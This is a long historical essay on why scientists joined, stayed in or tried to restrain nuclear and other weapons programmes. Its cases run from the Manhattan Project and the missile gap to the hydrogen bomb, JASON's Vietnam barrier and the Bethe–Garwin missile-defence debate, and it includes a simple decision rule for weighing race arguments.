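In June 1942, Germany decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, could not promise that an explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. German scientists continued small-scale research, mainly on a reactor, but had not achieved a chain reaction by the end of the war.

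The Manhattan Project began two months after that decision. The Allies had reasonable grounds for suspicion, because German chemists had discovered fission and Einstein had pointed out in his letter that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. But the Allies lacked reliable information about what the Germans had decided to do.

After the war the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall for six months and secretly recorded them. When news of Hiroshima came, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. In Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence of how much its government knew about the American one. Officials might have received reports and not believed them, or not passed them on. But the Allies kept the project secret, and to deter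 a German bomb they would have had to tell Hitler about their own, because a weapon can only deter an enemy who knows about it.

### Ellsberg and the missile gap

Daniel Ellsberg wrote an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy in 1944. In the summer of 1958 he went to work for RAND, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force, and the next year he took a permanent job there. (He later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.)

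The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and put the satellite Sputnik into orbit that October. In November a panel of advisers delivered the Gaither Report, warning President Eisenhower of a "missile gap". Ellsberg later wrote that by 1958 the Air Force and the CIA were predicting several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade.

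The exact number of Soviet missiles mattered because the United States relied on bombers to strike back after an attack. A few hundred missiles could have destroyed most of the bombers on the ground. The Soviet government could then have attacked without much fear of retaliation, or used the threat of attack to get what it wanted.

Ellsberg therefore thought he was helping to prevent a nuclear war. According to Belfield, who draws on Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect. When his former Harvard adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, he said he would gladly do the work unpaid.

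In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. For Ellsberg the finding also "virtually demolished" the belief that the Soviet Union was bent on conquest like Hitler's, because for about three years it could have built enough missiles for a surprise attack and had chosen not to.

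The Army and the Navy had doubted the missile gap in the 1950s. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says the government sidelined their objections and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. In October 1961, American officials told the Soviet government what they knew in a speech that Ellsberg helped to shape. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and led to the largest nuclear test in history nine days later, although Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech.

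The United States kept building missiles anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,054 of them. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scare brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. His own chronology gives some reason to doubt this, because the United States had already tried and failed to fly one in June 1957, before the Soviet success or Sputnik. Fear of a gap better explains how many missiles America built, and how quickly, than why it built them at all.

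### The race argument as a decision rule

Szilard and Ellsberg both made the race argument, which depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance that the rival is building the weapon, B the harm avoided by being first if the rival is building it, and C the harm done, whether or not there is a rival, by bringing the weapon into the world sooner. On average, building the weapon avoids a harm of qB and causes a harm of C, so it is justified only if qB > C, or equivalently, if q > C/B.

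Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 100 units of harm and C is 20. Building is justified only if q, the chance of a rival, is above 20 percent. A physicist who puts q at 50 percent in 1939 compares 50 with 20 and goes to work. If he learns in 1944 that the enemy almost certainly has no serious programme, he might lower q to 5 percent, in which case he compares 5 with 20 and should stop. He can reverse his choice without changing his mind about how terrible an enemy bomb would be or how dangerous his own is.

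We can use the same numbers to work out what good intelligence is worth. If the physicist builds the weapon without knowing whether the rival is building one, he gains 30 units on average, which is 50 minus 20. If he could first find out for certain, he would build only in the half of cases where the rival was building, and would gain 80 in each. His average gain would be 40, so the information is worth 10 units, or half the harm of building the weapon. General Groves did send a mission to Europe to investigate the German project, but it started work only at the end of 1943, after the Allies had landed in Italy.

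People who use the race argument tend to talk about B, and B has no obvious upper limit. If B is 2,000 instead of 100, because a victorious Hitler might rule for generations, then even a 2 percent chance of a rival justifies building. Someone who reasons like this will almost never find the evidence reassuring enough to stop. But C can grow in the same way, since a bomb built to stop Hitler might later be used in a war between other countries.

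Building the weapon also changes q, because a rival government that learns of the project may start its own or steal the results. Political scientists call the general problem the security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect itself and makes the other feel less safe.

Someone deciding whether to join also has to consider how much difference one person makes. If joining speeds the project up by a hundredth, it brings about a hundredth of the benefit and a hundredth of the harm, so whichever was larger for the whole project is still larger. If the project would go just as fast without the newcomer, both are close to zero and the race argument gives no reason to join.

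### Whether the scientists were right

Belfield thinks the scientists plausibly brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American national income in a single year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, because its spies had learned so much from the American project. Without that head start, Belfield suggests, the first bomb might have come after Stalin's death in 1953, when governments would have had a better chance of agreeing on international control.

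Wellerstein's account does not refute Belfield's claim, because Wellerstein is discussing Szilard's letter, while Belfield means all the scientists who argued for the bomb and worked on it. But a delay of a decade seems too long. Every major power knew about fission by 1939. By 1953 the United States was spending more than a tenth of its national income on defence, so a government that feared Stalin could easily have found 0.4 percent for a bomb. A delay of a few years is easier to believe, though nobody can test either figure.

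Defenders say the scientists should be judged by what they knew at the time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, though it presents their story as a warning, says that with so little intelligence to go on they were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942. Belfield also concedes that they were arguably right at the time. One reader replied to him that the tragedy was continuing after the German effort had stopped, not Einstein's letter. Einstein took a similar view in 1954, when he called signing the letter the one great mistake of his life but added that "there was some justification—the danger that the Germans would make them" (quoted in Shmoop's *Albert Einstein*).

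The decision rule supports the defenders for the early years. In 1939 a q of 50 percent was a reasonable guess, and people who had escaped from Hitler did not have to exaggerate B. The defence weakens with each later year that the project grew and nobody found any sign of a German bomb. By the end of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat found the evidence good enough to leave Los Alamos, but almost nobody else left.

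### When the rival was real

Two mistaken races are not enough evidence that people usually imagine their rivals. When a reader objected to his choice of cases, Belfield agreed that he had picked two memorable stories and had not tried to find out which error is more common. He does mention other false alarms. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had about 30 of the main type in 1956 and built only 93 of them in all, while the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers.

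But governments have also underestimated their rivals. Belfield notes an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to make an atomic bomb. Anyone who relied on that estimate in 1945 would have set q far too low for the next few years. By contrast, the Soviet physicist Flyorov correctly suspected an American project when he wrote to Stalin in 1942, and that project was about to become much larger.

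Britain's fear that Germany would outbuild it in dreadnoughts was partly justified. Germany was building a fleet to challenge the Royal Navy, but in 1909 British politicians and newspapers predicted that it would finish far more dreadnoughts by 1912 than it did.

Biological weapons are a useful test of the rule because the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other in opposite ways. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat. Partly for that reason, they broke the treaty and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, although the Americans had stopped theirs. The Americans did not know that the Soviets were building. Even if they had known, they would have had little reason to restart their own programme,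 because they already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and more biological weapons would not have protected anyone. In the terms of the rule, q was close to one, but B was so small that building was still not worth it.

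## Why so few scientists left the atomic bomb project

Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and he left when he learned that it would not. A Polish physicist, he had come to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (Nuclear Museum, *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*) that he spent months in "mental torture" over whether to work on a bomb. He finally justified it on the grounds that the Allies would need their own bomb to deter Hitler from using his. In August 1939 he asked his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Wertenstein refused to advise him but said that he would not do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat took a plan for bomb research to Chadwick.

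Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944. He saw how much money and labour the Americans needed and began to doubt that Germany could match them in the middle of a war. In March, at dinner in the Chadwicks' house, he heard General Groves remark that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Niels Bohr talked to him about a coming arms race between East and West. In October Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

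The head of security at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file that made Rotblat out to be a spy. He was supposedly planning to fly home, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could use the dates in the file to prove that the agents had invented conversations. But he had broken a security rule by visiting a woman in Santa Fe, whom he says he was helping through a bad time, and this left him vulnerable. The security chief let him go on condition that he told nobody why. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

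In his 1985 essay "Leaving the bomb project", which the Nuclear Museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat asked why others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought they should debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to work against its use once peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were happy to let somebody else decide what to do with their work.

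Many of the scientists planned to object later. Those who waited for the test on 16 July 1945 waited too long, because the government's advisers had already recommended, on 1 June, that the bomb be dropped on Japan without warning.

### How far to trust Rotblat's account

Almost everything known about Rotblat's motives comes from accounts he gave four decades or more after the event, and his versions differ. In 1985 he said Groves had called subduing the Soviets "the real purpose" of the bomb, but in 1989 he said Groves had called it "one purpose", which is much less shocking. Sherwin was surprised by Rotblat's October date, because the Allied mission found direct evidence about the German programme only later that year, but Rotblat said he was sure of the date.

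*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of his story. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the departure "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, though no less noble. Chadwick had his own reasons to let Rotblat go. He wanted him to revive the Liverpool laboratory, and wrote that Rotblat knew more about cyclotrons (particle accelerators) than anyone then in England. None of this disproves that Rotblat left because of Germany, but he had a sympathetic superior and a good job to go to, whereas most of his American colleagues would have had to ask Oppenheimer.

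Writers usually add that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, and Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, both state this without qualification. A writer in The New York Review of Books who had talked to Rotblat is more careful, saying he was the only one "as far as I know". Another physicist, Edward Condon, had resigned from Los Alamos in 1943 after about six weeks, but mainly over the security rules. The claim is probably true of the well-known scientists, but it is hard to establish for a project that employed more than 100,000 people, because the officials who kept Rotblat quiet would have done the same to anyone else who left for his reasons.

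### Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos

Robert Wilson, the young head of the research division, had been a pacifist before the war. Rotblat had worked in his cyclotron group. In early 1945, Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", as people at Los Alamos called the bomb. Oppenheimer warned Wilson that he would get into trouble with security. Wilson said it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

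About twenty people met in the cold cyclotron building. In the Nuclear Museum's 1982 *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson recalls an intense discussion of why they were still making a bomb when Germany was as good as beaten. He places it between January and April 1945. If he is right about the dates, Rotblat, a member of Wilson's own group, had already sailed, and nobody in the room knew that he had left over the same question.

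Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He argued that the delegates who would meet in San Francisco on 25 April to found the United Nations would organise the peace badly if they did not know that atomic bombs were possible. The scientists also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody had demonstrated it dramatically. Other countries could certainly make one if America could. The group therefore agreed to finish the bomb and show it to the world. Thorpe quotes Wilson as later saying that they went back to work "with missionary zeal" and that nobody had suggested leaving.

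So a new reason replaced the old one, and it too applied only until a certain date. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test. Oppenheimer could have replied that the organisation did not hold its first assembly until January 1946, when everyone already knew about the bomb. But Wilson mentions no second meeting to discuss whether the argument still held.

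### What the Chicago scientists asked for

The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the project by then. DuPont was producing the plutonium, and the Chicago scientists had more time to think than their colleagues at Los Alamos. They also distrusted the project's leaders, partly because they resented how DuPont had run the plutonium work.

On 2 June Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, briefed its staff on the conclusions of the Interim Committee, the group of officials and scientists that advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, led a committee of seven that wrote a reply in nine days. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted most of it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that other countries might have bombs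 within ten years, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. They wanted a demonstration first because they thought other governments would be less likely to trust America in negotiations if it used the bomb on Japan without warning. Vaynman (2005) quotes their request that the government treat the bomb's use as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

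In May, Joyce Stearns, one of the seven, had presented a list of possible targets, including Kyoto and Hiroshima, to the committee choosing them. Evidently, people could help plan the bombing and still have doubts about it.

Franck's committee meant the report for Stimson. Compton took it to Los Alamos, to the Interim Committee's scientific panel, which consisted of Compton himself, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the four answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in Ptak 2008). The Interim Committee kept to its recommendation. The panel had answered a narrower question than the one Franck's committee had raised, because a demonstration that failed to make Japan surrender might still have made arms control easier afterwards. Restricted Data found that the Manhattan Project made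 eight changes to the report before the public first read it in May 1946.

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to poll its scientists. About 250 were eligible and 150 voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gives these results:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
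| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

(The memo dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. Thursday the 12th is more likely, since Ptak places the poll before the test.)

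People have read the poll in opposite ways. Gizmodo repeats the reading that 87 percent favoured some military use, which is the total for the first three options. But 72 percent wanted a demonstration and a further chance to surrender before full use. The poll is hard to interpret because nobody defined the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan". It could mean bombing an isolated naval base or bombing Hiroshima. Compton forwarded the results on 24 July and wrote that he preferred this option, although he had told the government in June that he saw no alternative to military use.

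### Szilard's petition

Szilard had served on Franck's committee, and in July he tried to reach the president directly with a petition. According to the blog post *On July 4, 1945*, its first version described atomic bombs as "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked the president not to use them in the present phase of the war. In the covering letter he sent with it to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, Szilard pointed out that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and that scientists on the project would have less excuse for silence.

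Szilard and 69 others at Chicago ask for less in the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They ask Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan has been told the surrender terms in detail and has refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. They write that they had feared an atomic attack on America, and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. They also accept that atomic bombs might be an effective way to end the war.

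Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. The Nuclear Museum reports that Groves held it until August, and then one of Stimson's assistants filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Two later lists in the same government file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with its signers' job titles, concludes that somebody used the lists to retaliate against the signers. If so, the people who told Rotblat they feared for their careers had good reason.

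The scientists did not ask the government to stop making the bomb in any of these protests. Franck's committee and Wilson's group both needed a finished bomb to demonstrate, and Daniels's poll did not include the option of leaving it unfinished.

### Why they stayed

Rotblat learned unusually early, in October 1944, that Germany had no bomb, because Chadwick saw secret intelligence and told him. Franck's committee wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. Most scientists therefore kept their original reason for working on the bomb until May 1945, which left them about three months to reconsider before Hiroshima, compared with about ten for Rotblat.

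The best-documented explanation is that they found reasons to stay other than the fear of a German bomb. In September 1944, before Germany was beaten, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that most of the responsible men at Los Alamos saw their work as a mission that would fail if they dropped it at the laboratory stage. Teller declined to support Szilard's petition in July 1945 and wrote to him that "actual combat-use might even be the best thing", because it could convince people that the next war would be fatal. Nobel had made the same argument about terrible weapons when they were still hypothetical. The war with Japan was also still going on, which gave scientists who wanted to end it quickly a reason to stay.

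Secrecy is equally well documented, and it made a protest across the project very hard to organise. Oppenheimer refused to let Szilard's petition circulate at Los Alamos. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, recalls in his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that the rules prohibited telephone calls to Los Alamos. Wilson visited Chicago about once a month as a courier and heard talk there of a demonstration, but he did not know that Franck's committee had sent the government a formal proposal. Secrecy cannot explain why individuals at Los Alamos stayed after May, since everyone there who worked on the design knew that it was for a bomb and that Germany had surrendered.

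Several of these scientists later blamed the momentum of the work. Victor Weisskopf, who had cabled Szilard's secrecy plan to Paris in 1939, said he had secretly hoped that a bomb would prove impossible, but that the task itself gradually became the driving force. Constantly calculating deaths and radiation damage led to "a growing numbness". Richard Feynman said that when Germany was defeated he never reconsidered why he was there: "I simply didn't think." Bernard Feld remembered working at least fifteen hours a day. Wilson wrote that when Germany surrendered, leaving did not occur to him or, as far as he knew, to his friends, and he came to regret it. This seems odd, because he also remembered a meeting on that question a few months earlier, but perhaps the meeting had settled the matter for him.

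These are all recollections, and some of the men had reason to say they hadn't thought about leaving rather than that they had made a decision they now regretted. Records from 1945 confirm the pressure they describe. On 1 March Oppenheimer set up a committee that met every week to "ride herd on" the plutonium bomb and enforce the schedule. Szilard noticed the effect at the time, and wrote to Oppenheimer that people who had worked so hard on the bomb would naturally lean towards wanting it used.

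This kind of momentum differs slightly from sunk effort, which means carrying on because one has already invested so much. The evidence of sunk effort is stronger for the officials than for the scientists. In March 1945 Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard of nobody, and that backing out would badly damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. He also said that Germany's defeat would not remove the need to go ahead.

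Loyalty to colleagues, and above all to Oppenheimer, is largely a later explanation for why scientists stayed. Wilson wrote that it was hard to express the loyalty they had felt, and Philip Morrison, another physicist, called the work a labour of love. Thorpe and Shapin's *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* treats Oppenheimer's charisma as something that held the laboratory together. But loyalty had limits. When Oppenheimer needed a head for the research division in 1944, he tried three senior group leaders in turn, and each time the other two threatened to quit. The senior physicists therefore knew that they could threaten to resign, and they did so over who would be in charge of them. Wilson, who got the job instead, heard this from Oppenheimer and repeats it in *A Reluctant Division Leader*.

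Thorpe concludes from Rotblat's isolation that the project's organisation, rather than anyone's ideas or reasons, must explain why so few scientists left. This goes too far. Organisation probably explains why people like Feynman never asked whether they should stay, but Wilson's group did ask and accepted a bad answer.

### Whether a mass resignation would have changed anything

A walkout in early 1945 would have affected the two types of bomb differently. The uranium bomb, the type that destroyed Hiroshima, fired one piece of uranium into another, a design so simple that the scientists saw no need for a full test. They had finished the design by February and were mostly waiting for uranium from Oak Ridge. Resignations at Los Alamos would not have stopped the Oak Ridge factories, and the army could probably have assembled the bomb without most of the physicists.

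The plutonium bomb was more vulnerable because it needed shaped explosives, called lenses, to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly. On 19 February William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of turning the design into a usable weapon, still doubted that a properly tested version would be ready in 1945. Oppenheimer backed the lenses anyway at the end of that month. By April George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, could report that all his team's major research and design gambles had succeeded. In May he wrote that the work no longer resembled research and was mostly production, inspection and testing.

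If Kistiakowsky and a few dozen others had left before March, the plutonium bomb might well not have been ready that summer, and the United States would have had a single uranium bomb in August. Nagasaki might not have been bombed. Historians still argue about whether Japan would have surrendered after one bomb and the Soviet declaration of war. A walkout after Germany's surrender, when far more people had a reason to leave, would have come too late to matter much. Some workers, such as McAllister Hull, who supervised the casting of the lenses, were soldiers and could not resign.

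A threat to resign might have achieved more than resignation. Groves filed away Szilard's petition, but he could not easily have done the same with a letter from the scientists he needed to finish the plutonium bomb. They might have asked for a demonstration or a clearer warning to Japan, though they would still have had to change a plan already in motion. The Georgia Review's *Hell and Reason* quotes Groves's description of Truman's decision as "one of noninterference". The scientists who most wanted to change the plan were at Chicago, where the project no longer needed them.

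## Working on weapons in order to restrain them, 1949 to 1972

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had little say in how the government used it. After the war the government set up committees to get their advice, and by the end of 1957 some of them were advising the president directly. Many hoped to slow the arms race from these positions, and many also kept working on weapons.

The advocates who worked on weapons in order to restrain them relied on the inside-influence argument, as Anthropic later did. The argument holds only if an insider improves some decision and the gain outweighs both what his work adds to the weapon and what opponents outside lose when he keeps quiet. His influence also does not justify the work if officials would have listened to him without it.

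### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Adding fuel makes the explosion bigger, with no obvious upper limit. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller and several officials called for an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear work, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion on a programme to build a hydrogen bomb. On 30 October all eight members present advised against it, although they thought it had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Six wrote that the United States should never make such a bomb, because using it would kill civilians on an enormous scale. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called the bomb "an evil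 thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

In the same report, the committee asked for more uranium and plutonium production and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield, so it was not proposing disarmament. Its members may have wanted these measures for their own sake, but they were also offering the government another way to respond to the Soviet test.

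President Truman decided against them on 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said they could, he told them to go ahead. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked Oppenheimer and James Conant, another committee member, not to resign or criticise the decision in public, and both complied. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) notes that Oppenheimer's career as an adviser still ended in 1954 after his advice against the bomb, so his discretion kept him in that role for only a few more years.

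Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. The first American test of a full hydrogen bomb design, in November 1952, released the energy of about ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until November 1955, so even if the Americans had started only after a Soviet test, they would have been behind only briefly and would still have had a large atomic arsenal. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both men could be right, since waiting might have been safe for the United States without stopping the Soviet programme.

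### Bethe goes back to Los Alamos

Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949, Teller asked him to return and work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was tempted, but he refused after talking it over with Victor Weisskopf, who described what a war with such bombs would do.

Four days after Truman's decision, Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly asked the government to promise not to use the bomb first. Bethe also wrote an article for *Scientific American* in which he asked whether Americans could morally introduce a weapon of total annihilation into the world. The government objected that the article contained secrets. *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* (Winston, 2019) reports that 3,000 printed copies of the magazine were burned and the printers had to melt down the type.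 The magazine published the article with cuts that April.

After the Korean War began in June, Bethe changed his mind and agreed to work on the bomb, at first hoping to prove that nobody could make one. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Richard Garwin, a young physicist who drew up plans for the test device that summer, recalled in a talk for Bethe's centenary (*The Secret Hans*, 2006) that Bethe had doubts about the bomb but was willing to find out whether it was possible. Once Bethe was fairly sure it was possible, he assumed that Soviet physicists would find the answer too. He spent about half of 1952 at Los Alamos.

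In March 1968 he gave *The New York Times Magazine* two further reasons: somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and he thought that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He said it had seemed logical, but he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist".

These two reasons are in tension. The easier it was for Los Alamos to replace Bethe, the less his work sped up the bomb, but the less influence a threat to leave would have given him. There is no record that he ever made such a threat. He also did not need to design the bomb for the government to listen to him afterwards. Rabi had called it evil and did not join the design work, yet he took over from Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee in 1952, and in 1957 he helped persuade President Eisenhower to bring scientists into the White House.

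Bethe was never comfortable with what he had done, and testified in 1954 that his inner troubles had stayed with him and that he might have done the wrong thing. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he contrasts that decision with the one to build the atomic bomb and discusses chances governments later missed to slow the arms race. Garwin and Gottfried describe his life more kindly, as one spent making America safer, first by designing its bombs and later by warning about them.

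### JASON's barrier

Another group of scientists tried to restrain the Vietnam War by inventing an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. JASON is a group of academics, mostly physicists in its early years, who have met every summer since 1960 to work on problems for the Pentagon. In 1966 forty-seven scientists, some from JASON and others from a group around Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the war for Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. They reported that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South. The country had little industry to destroy, and it got most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and China.

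The scientists offered McNamara an electronic barrier instead. Aircraft would drop microphones and vibration detectors along the trails that brought men and supplies south, many of them through Laos. The detectors would radio their signals to aircraft circling overhead, analysts would work out where a column was moving, and other aircraft would attack it. The plan needed about 20 million small mines and 10,000 cluster bombs a month and would cost about $800 million a year. It was meant as an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, but it still relied on heavy bombing along the trails.

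McNamara approved the barrier in September 1966. In October he advised President Lyndon Johnson to build it and to stop increasing the bombing of the North, but the military chiefs objected to any limit. American aircraft dropped about 136,000 tons of bombs on North Vietnam in 1966 and 226,000 tons in 1967. When Johnson halted the bombing of the North in November 1968, the Air Force moved much of the bombing to Laos, where the sensors helped it find targets until early 1973.

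The scientists had told McNamara an unwelcome truth about the bombing, which probably added to his own doubts about the war. They could have done that without designing anything, but they went further because officials can easily ignore a critic who offers no alternative. However, the government could build the barrier they proposed without giving up the bombing it was meant to replace, and the scientists could not make it choose. George Kistiakowsky, who had led the explosives work at Los Alamos and helped plan the barrier, stopped advising the Pentagon early in 1968.

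*The Jasons*, a Physics Today review of Ann Finkbeiner's history of the group, calls the barrier JASON's most controversial contribution. Critics at the time were harsher. *Science Against The People*, a booklet about JASON by Brown, Brown and colleagues (1972), called the result "automated warfare" and gave a chapter to whom JASON's members answered to. The critics had a point, because the members worked part-time and in secret, then went home to their universities while other people ran the system.

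### Bethe and Garwin take on missile defence

In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a system to defend American cities against the small missile force that China was expected to build. Long-range Spartan missiles would destroy warheads in space with nuclear explosions, and short-range Sprint missiles would intercept any that got through.

Bethe and Garwin explained in *Scientific American* in March 1968 why an attacker could defeat such a system cheaply. With no air in space to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar may be unable to tell them apart. Air resistance separates them when they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then the defender has only seconds left and needs a missile close to the target. An attacker can also deliberately explode a warhead at high altitude. The explosion knocks electrons loose from the air, and the electrons absorb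 or bend radar waves, hiding whatever is coming behind. Bethe and Garwin expected even a light system to encourage the illusion that defence was possible and to lead to demands for a much larger one.

Their article gave senators and journalists technical reasons to doubt the Pentagon. Until then, officials had been able to dismiss such objections as the views of people without access to secrets. The article was also a rare case of insiders arguing in public against a programme the government had already chosen.

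Many of Sentinel's other opponents lived near the proposed sites and simply did not want nuclear missiles in the suburbs. Their main fear was an accidental explosion. Time's *The ABM* reports that David Inglis, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, took that danger seriously, while Bethe said that the safety of the system did not trouble him. Bethe was probably right about the engineering, but the residents' fear did a lot to stop Sentinel. President Richard Nixon's administration halted it in February 1969 and in March announced Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos in thinly populated places.

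### What Benjamin Wilson found

The historian Benjamin Wilson gives a much less flattering account of the article in *Strange Stability* (2025). As Matias (2026) summarises it in a review of the same name, Bethe and Garwin first submitted a draft that supported the system, and the magazine's editors used "assertive hand-holding" to bring them round to opposing it. Matias adds that later activists took the two men as models of the independent scientist without knowing that they were also making money from weapons contractors.

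Wilson repeated the charge in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026, writing that both men kept working privately for the policy they criticised. He traced their involvement back through government committees. According to him, the president's science advisory committee found "valid arguments" in 1960 for Nike Zeus, the army's first missile-defence system, and Bethe recommended spending $335 million on missile defence. In October 1965 a panel of the committee advised the government to design and evaluate a system and to continue research.

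An earlier document, *Memorandum for Dr. Killian* (1958), confirms how closely advisers and contractors worked together. It records a White House panel's discussion of Nike Zeus, and the guests included Bethe and two men from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was designing the system. Garwin remained an insider after the article. Two months later, in May 1968, a Pentagon task force he chaired reported on fighter aircraft, according to his list of papers, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts.

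The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published four replies to Wilson, by von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin, Garwin's son Tom, and the nuclear historian Barton Bernstein. Von Hippel had worked with both physicists.

In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) went through the documents, and some of his corrections are damaging. He points out that the 1960 advisers wrote that there "may be" valid arguments, which is more cautious than Wilson's version. He finds Bethe's letter about the money ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million. He also sees no good evidence that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952.

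The charge that Garwin hid his work is weak too. In July 1969 he wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard, and in the letter's third paragraph he said that he had contributed to the ideas used in the system. Wilson concedes that it is hard to say why the two men accepted the magazine's changes, but suggests they calculated that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. Bernstein fairly asks how Wilson knows this. Nobody can currently consult Bethe's papers to settle the matter, because the government has closed them for national security reasons.

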